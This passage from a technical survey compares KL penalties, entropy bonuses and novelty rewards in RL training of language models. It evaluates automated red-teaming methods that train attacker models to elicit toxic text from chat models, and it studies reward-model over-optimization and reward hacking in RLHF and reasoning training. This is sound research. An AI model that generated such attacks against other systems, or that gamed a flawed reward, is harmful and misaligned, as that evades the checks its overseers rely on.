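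The constraint applies to the average toxicity score, so an attack scoring 0.96 still helps more than one scoring 0.83. Zhao and colleagues' argument that the constraint lets the policy treat the two equally therefore isn't quite right. For a fixed memory, the constrained problem has the same best policy as an ordinary weighted reward with the right weight. Any benefit from the constraint itself must then come from adjusting the weight during training as the attacker improves, or from making a good weight easier to find.

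Tuning the novelty weights matters when the target model changes. The success rate of Hong's method at its default weights fell sharply against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are harder to attack. Hong and colleagues had listed the need to tune the novelty weights as a limitation.

### When the reward is also the yardstick

Hong and colleagues measured diversity with almost the same formulas they used as novelty rewards. High scores therefore confirm that the model learned to earn these rewards while still provoking toxic text, but they are weaker evidence that its prompts exposed more kinds of failure. These metrics also put the entropy bonus at a disadvantage, since neither measures entropy. If the researchers had ranked the runs by entropy, the bonus might well have looked like the most useful term. The SelfBLEU reward's effect on embedding diversity is more convincing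 than its effect on SelfBLEU diversity, because the reward doesn't use embeddings.

In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, the version of DiveR-CT that compared prompts with the whole memory had the highest embedding distance, which is almost exactly what its reward measured. The nearest-neighbor version did better on the other three diversity measures, including an n-gram measure not shown in the table. A researcher who looked only at embedding distance would have chosen the whole-memory version. Similarly, when Beutel and colleagues rewarded attempts for differing in style, style diversity rose from 0.38 to 0.48 but overall diversity didn't improve.

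In *RedRFT*, Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier work for measuring diversity with novelty rewards recorded during training. The memory keeps growing, so later prompts are compared with more examples than earlier ones. This criticism doesn't apply to Hong's main diversity results, which come from sets of successful prompts. Zheng and colleagues instead recalculated each prompt's diversity against the final memory and excluded gibberish. Their own method beat the others by a large margin on text continuation but was only comparable to them on instruction following. It used the new diversity measure as its reward, so part of its lead may again come from optimizing the metric.

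Measures of attack success have the same weakness, because the classifier that supplies the reward is usually also used to score the attacks. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama 2's chat model, but some of the published responses are polite, confused and not obviously toxic. Zhao and colleagues rescored their attacks with a classifier that wasn't used in training. The success rate of plain reinforcement learning fell substantially, while DiveR-CT's stayed higher than those of the other methods at similar training scores.

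The ranking of methods can reverse when they are compared on a measure outside the reward. Beutel and colleagues checked how often attacks met their assigned goal. The rate was 15% with the rule-based and similarity rewards alone, but only 3% for the multi-attempt versions that scored higher on diversity. It was 1% for Hong's method, although its reward did not include the goals.

Another way to evaluate a red-team model is to measure how well its attacks cover known attacks that were not used in its training. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind and finds that coverage levels off during training for the reinforcement learning methods it studies. It reports that a model can satisfy a diversity regularizer by rewording a few strategies.

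Using the novelty methods' prompts to make a model safer gives better evidence that the methods found something useful. Zhao and colleagues trained small GPT-2-based assistants to refuse the successful attacks from each method, then tested them on separate red-teaming benchmarks. Prompts from Hong's method gave better protection than those from plain reinforcement learning, and DiveR-CT's gave the best. This supports adding the entropy bonus and novelty rewards to the reward and KL penalty, but the experiment compared only whole methods, so it can't separate the effect of the entropy bonus from that of the novelty rewards.

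## What ablations in RLHF and reasoning training found

Researchers in RLHF and reasoning training usually judge a regularizer by whether it improves the model's answers. Their ablations rarely measure the variety of those answers directly, and many replace one term with another instead of removing each in turn.

### A KL penalty and pretraining gradients

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the objective

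$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}[\log\pi(z)],$$

where the reference policy is the SFT model and z is a text from the pretraining data. The last term, known as pretraining gradients, keeps training the model to predict ordinary text. Up to a constant, maximizing it minimizes the KL divergence from the pretraining data to the policy. Both terms therefore hold the model near an earlier state. But the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while the pretraining term covers text that those prompts might never bring up.

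Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. With that penalty alone, their models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and a French-to-English translation test. Adding pretraining gradients reduced these drops on every benchmark and barely changed labelers' preferences, but the final models still scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

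Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of increasing the KL coefficient β. The reward fell significantly, and the SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference policy gave similar results, so the problem wasn't just that the SFT model had already lost these skills. At one weight, the pretraining term reversed the declines on both benchmarks and reduced the reward only slightly. They varied the weights of both terms, and no KL penalty they tried could replace the pretraining gradients.

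### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far a policy moves from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, trained policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

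As a policy moves away from the initial model, its gold score first rises and then falls. With d as the square root of KL(π||π_init), the curve for reinforcement learning is approximately

$$R=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. If a were three times b, for example, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of about 55 nats and return to its starting level at about 403.

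Gao and colleagues trained a policy with several values of the KL penalty coefficient β. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same for every β, though the penalized runs had higher proxy scores. A larger β made the gold score level off earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Every run also used PPO, which already limits each update much as a step penalty does. That limit slowed the drift from the initial model and seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. The experiment therefore tested what a KL penalty adds to PPO, where a benefit is harder to show than in unregularized training. It also measured only quality, so a penalized policy and one stopped early could still differ in the variety of their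 outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### Several reward models and a KL penalty

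Over-optimization exploits errors in the reward model, so another remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward for outputs on which they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. If three models score an answer 2, 2 and 5, the worst-case reward is 2. The average is 3 and the variance is 2, so with a variance weight of 0.25 the uncertainty-weighted reward is 2.5.

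*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both ensemble methods. With best-of-N sampling, neither showed any over-optimization. Final performance was up to about 30% better than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. The ensembles matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty weight tested.

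Two regularizers with the same purpose worked better together than either did alone. A likely reason is that reward models trained on similar data can share an error, which makes their agreement misleading. A KL penalty still restrains the policy in that case, because it discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, whether or not the reward models agree about them.

### An entropy bonus without a KL penalty

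If the entropy inside the KL penalty were what makes it useful in RLHF, an entropy bonus alone should work about as well. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tried this with Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts. They removed the KL penalty and changed the reward to

$$r(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x),$$

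an entropy bonus divided by the length of the response. GPT-4o mini then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized at every bonus weight when trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits training with a KL penalty. Results were much better at 10⁻⁷, but the bonus contributed little to the improvement. With the bonus weight α set to zero, the model still won about 50% of comparisons, compared with 30–35% for the SFT model and 50–55% for good runs with a KL penalty.

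The larger model did worse. Without a KL penalty, no version beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁸, although training with the penalty succeeded at 20 times that rate over the same number of steps. Tightening the clipping threshold from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 didn't help either.

Entropy rose in the over-optimized runs and fell in the successful ones, and Çağatan and Akgün infer that the entropy bonus makes reward hacking worse. The correlation doesn't establish this, because drifting into strange text may itself make a policy less predictable. Still, it isn't surprising that an entropy bonus would cause problems, because on its own it pushes the model toward random text.

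Penalizing entropy prevented over-optimization in the smaller model at the higher learning rate, but in the larger model it either stalled learning or allowed over-optimization again.

The KL divergence was not a reliable warning of over-optimization either. The two models ended at almost the same KL divergence from their reference policies, but only the larger one had over-optimized. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies of two sizes reached their best gold scores at nearly the same divergence.

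Training on fixed data can work without a reference policy. SimPO, a relative of DPO, compares the average log probability per token of a preferred and a rejected response, and requires a margin between them. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO's loss from the entropy-bonus objective, but the derivation is exact only for responses of equal length. They suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin provide some of the stability that a reference policy would otherwise provide.

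### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty in reasoning training

RLVR has no learned reward model for the policy to exploit, and developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning omitted it, while ProRL kept it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also omits the penalty, citing earlier reports of better performance and broader exploration without it.

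*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice on three sizes of Qwen3 base model, which it trained on about 12,000 math problems. The table shows the average results over six math benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of individual answers that were correct, followed by pass@16.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 30.6 / 49.5 | 42.5 / 59.1 | 49.9 / 64.6 |
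| KL penalty in the loss | 30.6 / 50.9 | 48.7 / 68.3 | 45.7 / 61.8 |
| KL penalty in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Future KL | 30.7 / 52.2 | 46.5 / 66.6 | 53.6 / 72.6 |

Adding the usual penalty to the loss left the smallest model's accuracy unchanged, raised the middle one's by 6 points and lowered the largest one's by 4. Researchers who tested only one size could have concluded that the penalty was useless, valuable or harmful, depending on the size they chose. However, some of the differences may come from variation between training runs, which the paper's error estimates don't include because they come from resampling answers.

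Yao and colleagues trace the collapse in the third row to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, this division makes GRPO maximize

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

for each problem, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before the division distorts that objective.

Suppose a group contains four correct answers, each with a reward of 1. Without a KL penalty in the reward, their advantages are all zero. If their log-ratios between policy and reference are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and β is 0.01, the penalty lowers the rewards to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. After normalization, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Dividing β by a hundred would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The penalty therefore determines the group's whole update, however small β is.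 Shah and colleagues got their best accuracy with a penalty in the reward, so whether that placement works seems to depend on the rest of the algorithm.

Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this problem but omits the later tokens' part of the sequence-level gradient. Yao and colleagues' method, future KL, restores it after GRPO has normalized the reward:

$$A_t=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_j|x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j|x,y_{<j})}.$$

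Future KL gave the best results in the largest model, with higher entropy and less drift than the penalty in the loss, but the ordinary penalty did better in the 4-billion-parameter model.

The new method changes the strength of the penalty as well as its form. If 2,000 tokens remain and each has a log-ratio of 0.01, the sum is 20. With β at 0.01, the first token's advantage falls by 0.2, compared with 0.0001 if the penalty counts only that token's log-ratio. Some of the gain in the largest model could therefore come from a stronger penalty. Comparing the two versions at their best values of β would help separate these effects.

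Yao and colleagues also compared reverse KL, KL(π||π_ref), with forward KL in the smallest model. Reverse KL worked better, and they suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. With the k3 estimator, average pass@16 was 52.4% for reverse KL, 49.5% without any penalty and 47.8% for forward KL. Forward KL had worked better in Li and colleagues' SQL experiments, but their version also rehearsed the starting model's correct answers.

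Subtracting an average penalty as a baseline mattered about as much as the direction of the KL penalty. When Yao and colleagues did this, reverse KL fell from 52.4% to 47.9%, leaving it only 1.5 points ahead of forward KL.

### Entropy bonuses in reasoning training

Three papers compare plain GRPO with GRPO plus an entropy bonus on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on versions of the same set of training problems: the paper by Hao and colleagues, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, in percent. Chen and colleagues used an easier set of benchmarks, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

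| Source | GRPO | With entropy bonus | With higher upper clipping threshold | Authors' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 44.2 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 48.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 45.5 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 51.4 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 56.1 |

The entropy bonus changed accuracy by +0.3, +2.3 and −1.0 points in the three papers, and a higher clipping threshold did better in all three. But the bonus was only a baseline for the methods the papers proposed. Xu and colleagues fixed its weight at 0.01, and careful tuning might have improved its results.

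Chen and colleagues found that the bonus had almost no effect on the average score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Outside mathematics, it lowered the math model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.2% to 29.6%, and raised its score on a coding benchmark from 15.8% to 17.3%.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an entropy bonus raised average accuracy but lowered average pass@32 on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 66.6%, even though such a bonus should be most useful when a model has many attempts. After about 400 training steps, entropy grew out of control and responses became much longer, which a shorter run would not have shown. The accuracy figures may not reflect this either, because the researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps and reported the one with the highest average on the test benchmarks.

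Their results for the bonus are inconsistent. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@8 is 46.9% and pass@16 is 43.9%, but extra attempts can't reduce the share of problems solved. The reported values must include an error or come from different samples.

A change with no entropy term helped more than the bonus. When Xu and colleagues made one update per batch instead of eight, GRPO's average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 50.1% and its pass@32 from 71.1% to 72.7%. Entropy still fell to nearly zero. The model with the bonus had much higher entropy but solved fewer problems in 32 attempts, so keeping token entropy high is a poor goal in itself. (The learning rate also differed, so the number of updates may not explain the whole gain.)

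The measured value of a bonus also depends on what else restrains the policy. Hao and colleagues repeated their comparison with almost no clipping. GRPO averaged 44.9% without the bonus and 46.0% with it, a gain of 1.1 points compared with 0.3 in the first comparison. The difference is too small to be conclusive, and the bonus drove entropy up rapidly with so little clipping.

### Replacing the uniform bonus with token-level control

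Instead of a uniform bonus, the three papers propose methods that change how strongly the reward updates individual tokens.

Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy. The estimate depends on the token's probability, its advantage, whether clipping applies, and the current entropy at that position. If Δ is the estimated change, the update gets the weight

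$$w=\exp\left(-c\,\frac{|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}\right),$$

where the maximum is over the batch and c sets the smallest weight, which was 0.7. An update with half the largest effect gets a weight of about 0.84, and one with no effect keeps its full weight. STEER slows large increases in entropy as well as large decreases, and never rewards randomness for its own sake.

STEER raised average accuracy over GRPO by 4.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over two training runs, and by 2.3 points on a 14-billion-parameter model. It also had the highest success rates on AIME problems with 256 to 1,024 attempts. Gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points on coding tasks and were about one point with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The estimates of entropy change are less precise than the paper suggests. They had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true changes, though this was far better than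 an earlier estimator's.

Some selective methods made results worse. Hao and colleagues found that giving larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions can make entropy fall faster, because updates at those positions change entropy the most. One method that does this lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.9% to 41.0%. Clip-Cov, which blocks updates to some of the tokens expected to reduce entropy most, raised accuracy by 1.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 1.7 points on the 14-billion-parameter model.

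Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, sorts updates into those that raise entropy and those that lower it. It multiplies the first group by 1+s and the second by 1−s, where

$$s=\frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

and I and D are the total estimated increase and decrease. If D is 3 and I is 1, s is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5.

Compared with GRPO with one update per batch, OPEFO raised average accuracy from 50.1% to 52.4% and pass@32 from 72.7% to 73.9%. The paper's ablation makes OPEFO's parts look more useful than they are because it lists one-update GRPO at 45.5%, which is the eight-update version's score in the main results. Measured against the correct 50.1%, strengthening only the entropy-raising updates raises accuracy by 0.7 points, and weakening only the entropy-lowering ones raises it by 0.2. Using a constant s of 0.001 lowers it by 0.3.

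Xu and colleagues chose that constant because it was the average value of s during training. If that was the average, OPEFO typically changed the weight of an update by about a tenth of a percent. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 2.3 points, and repeated runs would help rule out chance.

Chen and colleagues control entropy with clipping thresholds that are looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones, and that change during training. The version that did best on the math model raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. This schedule fits Dai and colleagues' finding that a surprise bonus worked best when they removed it late in training. Halfway through training, Chen and colleagues' methods were about as accurate as the baselines with one attempt but did better with several.

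The best schedule depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising and then lowering entropy averaged 47.4%, slightly below the 47.8% from a fixed higher threshold, while letting entropy rise and fall repeatedly reached 48.4%. Chen and colleagues tested three schedules, so choosing the best one for each model somewhat inflates the reported gain.

### The results compared

The table lists the main comparisons. Changes are in percentage points, and a dash means diversity wasn't measured. Pass@k is only an indirect measure of diversity, because it also rises when individual answers become more accurate.

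| Setting | Terms tested | Design | Effect on quality | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues | Pretraining gradients, KL penalty | Add the first, or increase the second | Pretraining gradients restored most lost skills; a larger β did not | – |
| RLHF, Gao and colleagues | KL penalty | Vary β | No gain over early stopping | – |
| RLHF, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Ensemble, KL penalty | Vary both | With PPO, only both together eliminated over-optimization | – |
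| RLHF, Çağatan and Akgün | Entropy bonus | Replace the KL penalty | No clear benefit at 1B; worse than SFT at 2.8B | Entropy rose in failed runs |
| RLVR, Yao and colleagues | KL penalty in the loss | Add to GRPO at 1.7B, 4B and 30B | 0, +6.2, −4.2 | Pass@16: +1.4, +9.2, −2.7 |
| RLVR, Yao and colleagues | Future KL | Replace the KL penalty in the loss at the same sizes | +0.1, −2.2, +7.9 | Pass@16: +1.3, −1.7, +10.8 |
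| RLVR, Yao and colleagues | Forward KL | Replace reverse KL at 1.7B, with k3 | – | Higher entropy; pass@16: −4.6 |
| RLVR, Xu and colleagues | Entropy bonus | Add to GRPO | +2.3 | Entropy grew out of control; pass@32: −4.5 |
| RLVR, Hao and colleagues | Entropy bonus | Add to GRPO, with normal and minimal clipping | +0.3, +1.1 | Entropy rose rapidly with minimal clipping |
| RLVR, Chen and colleagues | Entropy bonus | Add to GRPO on two models | −1.0, −0.1 | – |
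| RLVR, Hao and colleagues | STEER | Add to GRPO at 7B and 14B | +4.4, +2.3 | At 7B, best AIME results with 256 or more attempts |
| RLVR, Xu and colleagues | OPEFO | Add to GRPO with one update per batch | +2.3 | Stable entropy; pass@32: +1.2 |
| RLVR, Chen and colleagues | Scheduled clipping, entropy up then down | Replace fixed clipping on two models | +4.7, +0.8 | Better pass@k halfway through training on the math model |

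## Why overlapping terms might each help: four arguments tested

Combining regularizers has helped in some ablations, hurt in some and made no difference in others, so an explanation of why it helps should also predict when it won't. There are four plausible arguments: the terms may have different optimal policies, act differently during training, block ways of exploiting each other, or matter at different stages. All four apply only if a measured gain comes from the added term, and not from badly chosen weights on the terms left after the ablation.

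### Different best policies

The simplest argument for combining a KL penalty with an entropy bonus has three premises. First, some policies are optimal under the combination but not under either term alone, at any weight. Second, some of those policies are better for users than any that a single term can produce. Third, training gets close enough to the optimal policy for the difference to matter.

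For most reference policies, the first claim follows from the algebra of the two-term optimum. Whether the extra policies are better depends on what people measure. Optimizing with a KL penalty alone gives the highest expected reward for any given KL divergence from the reference, and optimizing with an entropy bonus alone gives the highest for any given entropy. So if people compare policies only on reward and KL divergence, or only on reward and entropy, one well-tuned term does at least as well as both. Combining the terms can do better only if people care about at least three things, such as reward, variety and coherence.

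Language tasks can meet this condition when the reward has errors. Suppose the reference policy recommends a book 60% of the time, a scarf 37% and a concert ticket 2%. The remaining 1% is spread evenly over a million nonsense texts. The reward model gives a reward of 1 to each gift and, by mistake, to a thousand of the nonsense texts. The other nonsense texts get 0. The table shows the best policies when the weights are small enough to make zero-reward texts negligible.

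| Terms | Ticket | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 2.0% | 0.001% |
| Both, β = 3α | 4.4% | 0.08% |
| Both, β = α | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Entropy bonus alone | 0.1% | 99.7% |

No KL penalty alone could raise the ticket's probability above about 2%, and no entropy bonus alone could bring the probability of nonsense below 99.7%. Adding a modest bonus to the penalty doubles the ticket's probability with little downside. But the example depends on the faulty reward. If all the nonsense earned 0, a small entropy bonus alone would give each gift about a third of the probability and almost eliminate nonsense.

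Regularizers also move the best policy away from the one with the highest reward. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the reward lost this way shrinks exponentially as the weight falls, whereas earlier bounds guaranteed only a proportional decline. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the older bound allows a loss of 0.069, but the actual loss is 0.00005. The choice of regularizer therefore hardly affects expected reward when the weights are small compared with the differences in reward. It mainly determines how the policy divides probability among equally good answers, so this argument explains gains in variety better than gains in single-answer accuracy.

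The argument's weak premise is that training gets near the best policy. In Hong and colleagues' red-teaming experiments, changing the entropy weight should have greatly altered the best policy, but the results hardly changed until the weight reached 1.0. In GX-Chen and colleagues' random-number task, most runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, although the best policy would produce both.

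Soft Preference Learning is the best evidence for the argument, because giving entropy its own weight improved the trade-off between quality and diversity in chat. However, Omura and colleagues got better scores by giving entropy slightly less weight than the KL penalty gives it, which supports separate weights but not an added bonus. A decisive test would use a task small enough to compute the best policies and train to convergence. If runs with a single term matched every combination of reward, variety and coherence that the combined terms reached, different optima could not explain the combined terms' advantage.

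### Averaging errors with a step penalty

Two terms with the same best policy could differ in how well they help training reach it. Reinforcement learning works from noisy estimates, so if one term averages out the noise and another stops old estimates from lingering, a developer might need both.

The theory behind this argument comes mostly from value iteration, which estimates the total future reward q(s,a) from taking action a in situation s. It repeatedly updates each estimate using the immediate reward and the estimated value of what comes next, and changes the policy to favor actions with high estimates. A discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, which makes the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

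Without a regularizer, the policy always takes the action with the highest latest estimate, so one bad estimate can change its choice. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, analyzed what happens when a step penalty with weight λ holds each policy near the previous one. If the policy starts out uniform and each update is exact,

$$\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,e^{q_k/\lambda}\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k}q_j\Big).$$

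The policy now depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, and therefore on their average. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, they nearly cancel, although every estimate is off by 1.

Vieillard and colleagues use this averaging to bound how far the policy can fall short of the best one. Their bound depends on the average error and grows linearly with the horizon H, whereas in earlier bounds for such algorithms, errors accumulated and the total grew with the square of H. At H = 100, the slower growth alone makes a factor of 100 difference. However, averaging slows progress when the estimates have no errors, because the average still contains the crude estimates from the start of training.

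An entropy bonus with weight α makes the policy forget. The update becomes

$$\pi_{k+1}\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1-m}{\alpha}\sum_{j=0}^{k}m^{j}q_{k-j}\Big),\qquad m=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}.$$

This is a moving average, in which each estimate counts m times as much as the next newer one. With λ = 0.09 and α = 0.01, m is 0.9, and an estimate from 20 updates ago has about 12% of the newest one's weight. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the moving average after many updates, relative to that of a single estimate, is

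$$(1-m)^2\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}m^{2j}=\frac{1-m}{1+m}.$$

This is 1/19 at m = 0.9 and 1/3 at m = 0.5. With an entropy bonus and no step penalty, m is zero and nothing is averaged. So the two terms have different effects here, and an entropy bonus alone has no such benefit in this theory.

Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, isolated the effect on training more cleanly. They let both weights shrink towards zero while keeping m fixed. In that limit, neither term changes the best policy, but the moving average remains. After K updates, the part of the error due to the starting point falls as 1/K with the step penalty alone and as $m^K$ with both terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about H²/ε updates with the step penalty alone and 1/(1−m) with both. For H = 100, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.99,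 that is a million updates compared with a hundred.

The combined method needs fewer updates but uses more samples for each, so it saves proportionally less data than updates. Kozuno and colleagues show that its total number of samples is close to the minimum any algorithm could need. They add that the step penalty alone also comes close to this minimum, but only for accuracies finer than 1/H². For the combination, their guarantee for the final policy starts at 1/H. With H = 100, these thresholds are 0.0001 and 0.01. Adding the second term therefore extends the near-optimal guarantee to coarser accuracies without changing the basic rate.

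Vieillard and colleagues also trained neural networks, for which some of their theory's assumptions fail. They varied the weights of both terms on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on the Atari game Asterix. The step penalty helped, as did including the regularizers in the value estimates and not just in the policy update. The entropy bonus worked better with the penalty than without it. But they concluded that the step penalty alone might be sufficient, so the experiments only weakly support using both terms, even in the setting where the theory gives them separate roles.

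The conference reviewers of *Leverage the Average* praise the theory but point to the small number of test environments. One reviewer also notes that Cartpole has few enough actions to compute the regularized policy exactly. Testing with the exact policy could have shown whether the observed effects came from errors in estimating values or in updating the policy.

### What changes when the reference is fixed

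The KL penalty in RLHF normally uses a fixed reference, which removes the averaging. An exact update towards the best policy for the latest estimate gives

$$\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{q_k/\beta}.$$

Earlier estimates no longer appear. A larger β weakens the policy's response to an error, but errors from different updates don't cancel. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which brings token-level value learning to RLHF, uses this kind of penalty, with the SFT model as its reference.

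Language model training still has some averaging from other sources. Clipping and small learning rates keep each policy close to the previous one, much as a step penalty does. If we represent them by a step penalty with weight λ and add the two usual terms, the exact update is

$$\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k^{\,m}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\lambda+\alpha+\beta)}\;e^{q_k/(\lambda+\alpha+\beta)},\qquad m=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha+\beta}.$$

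In this formula, α and β affect the memory m only through their sum. With λ = 0.9, a KL penalty of 0.1 gives m = 0.9, and so does a penalty of 0.05 with a bonus of 0.05. The fixed-reference penalty thus has the same role as the entropy bonus, which is to make the policy forget old estimates. The two differ only in what the policy returns to as it forgets. Value iteration theory therefore gives a reason to combine either term with a limit on step size, but not with the other term.

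Some methods have no fixed reference. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, covers training where many machines generate text while another updates the model, so the samples come from a policy several updates old. Zhang penalizes divergence from the policy that generated each sample and uses no separate reference model. Repeated updates of this kind could average errors as in Vieillard and colleagues' theory, though Zhang's stated purpose is to learn from delayed samples without clipping or importance weights. Adding an entropy bonus to such a method would have an effect that the KL penalty doesn't already have.

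The choice of reference can matter a great deal, as a small experiment illustrates. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, trained agents on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, the largest being the farthest from the start. Each agent had 500 rounds of 500 samples, and the researchers ran every setting 20 times. With strong regularization, no method reached even the middle reward. With very weak regularization, all of them learned to reach only the middle one. At intermediate strengths, methods that penalized divergence from the previous policy sometimes found the largest reward. A method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed weight never learned the best policy. That method's penalty is equivalent to a constant entropy bonus, and a pretrained language model is a far more useful reference than random moves. The result is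 therefore a reason for caution about fixed penalties in general, but it doesn't show that RLHF's reference causes the same failure.

Other assumptions fail too. Averaging removes errors that vary from one update to the next, but if a reward model overrates a certain kind of text by 0.5 every time, the average is also 0.5 too high. The better dependence on the horizon may not help either, because the horizon is a single step if training treats a whole response as one action, as it does in the simplest account of RLHF and RLVR. GRPO also doesn't build each value estimate on the previous one, so its errors don't accumulate as they do in value iteration.

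### Do two terms learn faster than one?

A different line of theory does cover fixed references, and it concerns how many samples a regularized learner needs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that this number can grow like 1/ε as the allowed error ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² without regularization. Ignoring constants, for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 1/(βε) = 10,000 samples with regularization and 1/ε² = 1,000,000 without it.

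The improvement arises because the regularized optimum changes smoothly with the estimated rewards. Suppose one answer is better by 0.01, but the learner estimates that it is worse by 0.01. An unregularized learner always picks the wrong answer and loses 0.01. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, a regularized learner gives the better answer a probability of 47.5% instead of the optimal 52.5%. Its loss in the regularized objective is about 0.0005. For small estimation errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error divided by β, and the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

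This advantage applies to a particular goal, though. Zhao, Ye and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best regularized policy. If the developer really wants the highest reward, β has to shrink along with ε, and the advantage goes away. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extends the result to tasks with many steps and gives nearly matching upper and lower limits over a wide range of accuracies. For K combinations of situation and action, the required number of samples is, apart from logarithms, about

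$$\frac{KH^3}{\epsilon\,\max(\epsilon,\beta)}.$$

This rate is faster than 1/ε² when β is larger than ε. If regularization is used only to find the unregularized optimum, the rate returns to 1/ε². When β is very large, no learning is needed. In a one-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 10, for example, the untrained reference is already within 0.0125 of the best regularized score. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from choosing an easier target.

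*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related guarantee for online learning, again with a fixed reference. None of these results shows an advantage to using two terms instead of one. A KL penalty plus an entropy bonus is equivalent to a single KL penalty with weight α+β and a flattened reference. Since Liu's upper limit doesn't depend on the reference, it is the same for this combination as for an ordinary KL penalty of weight α+β.

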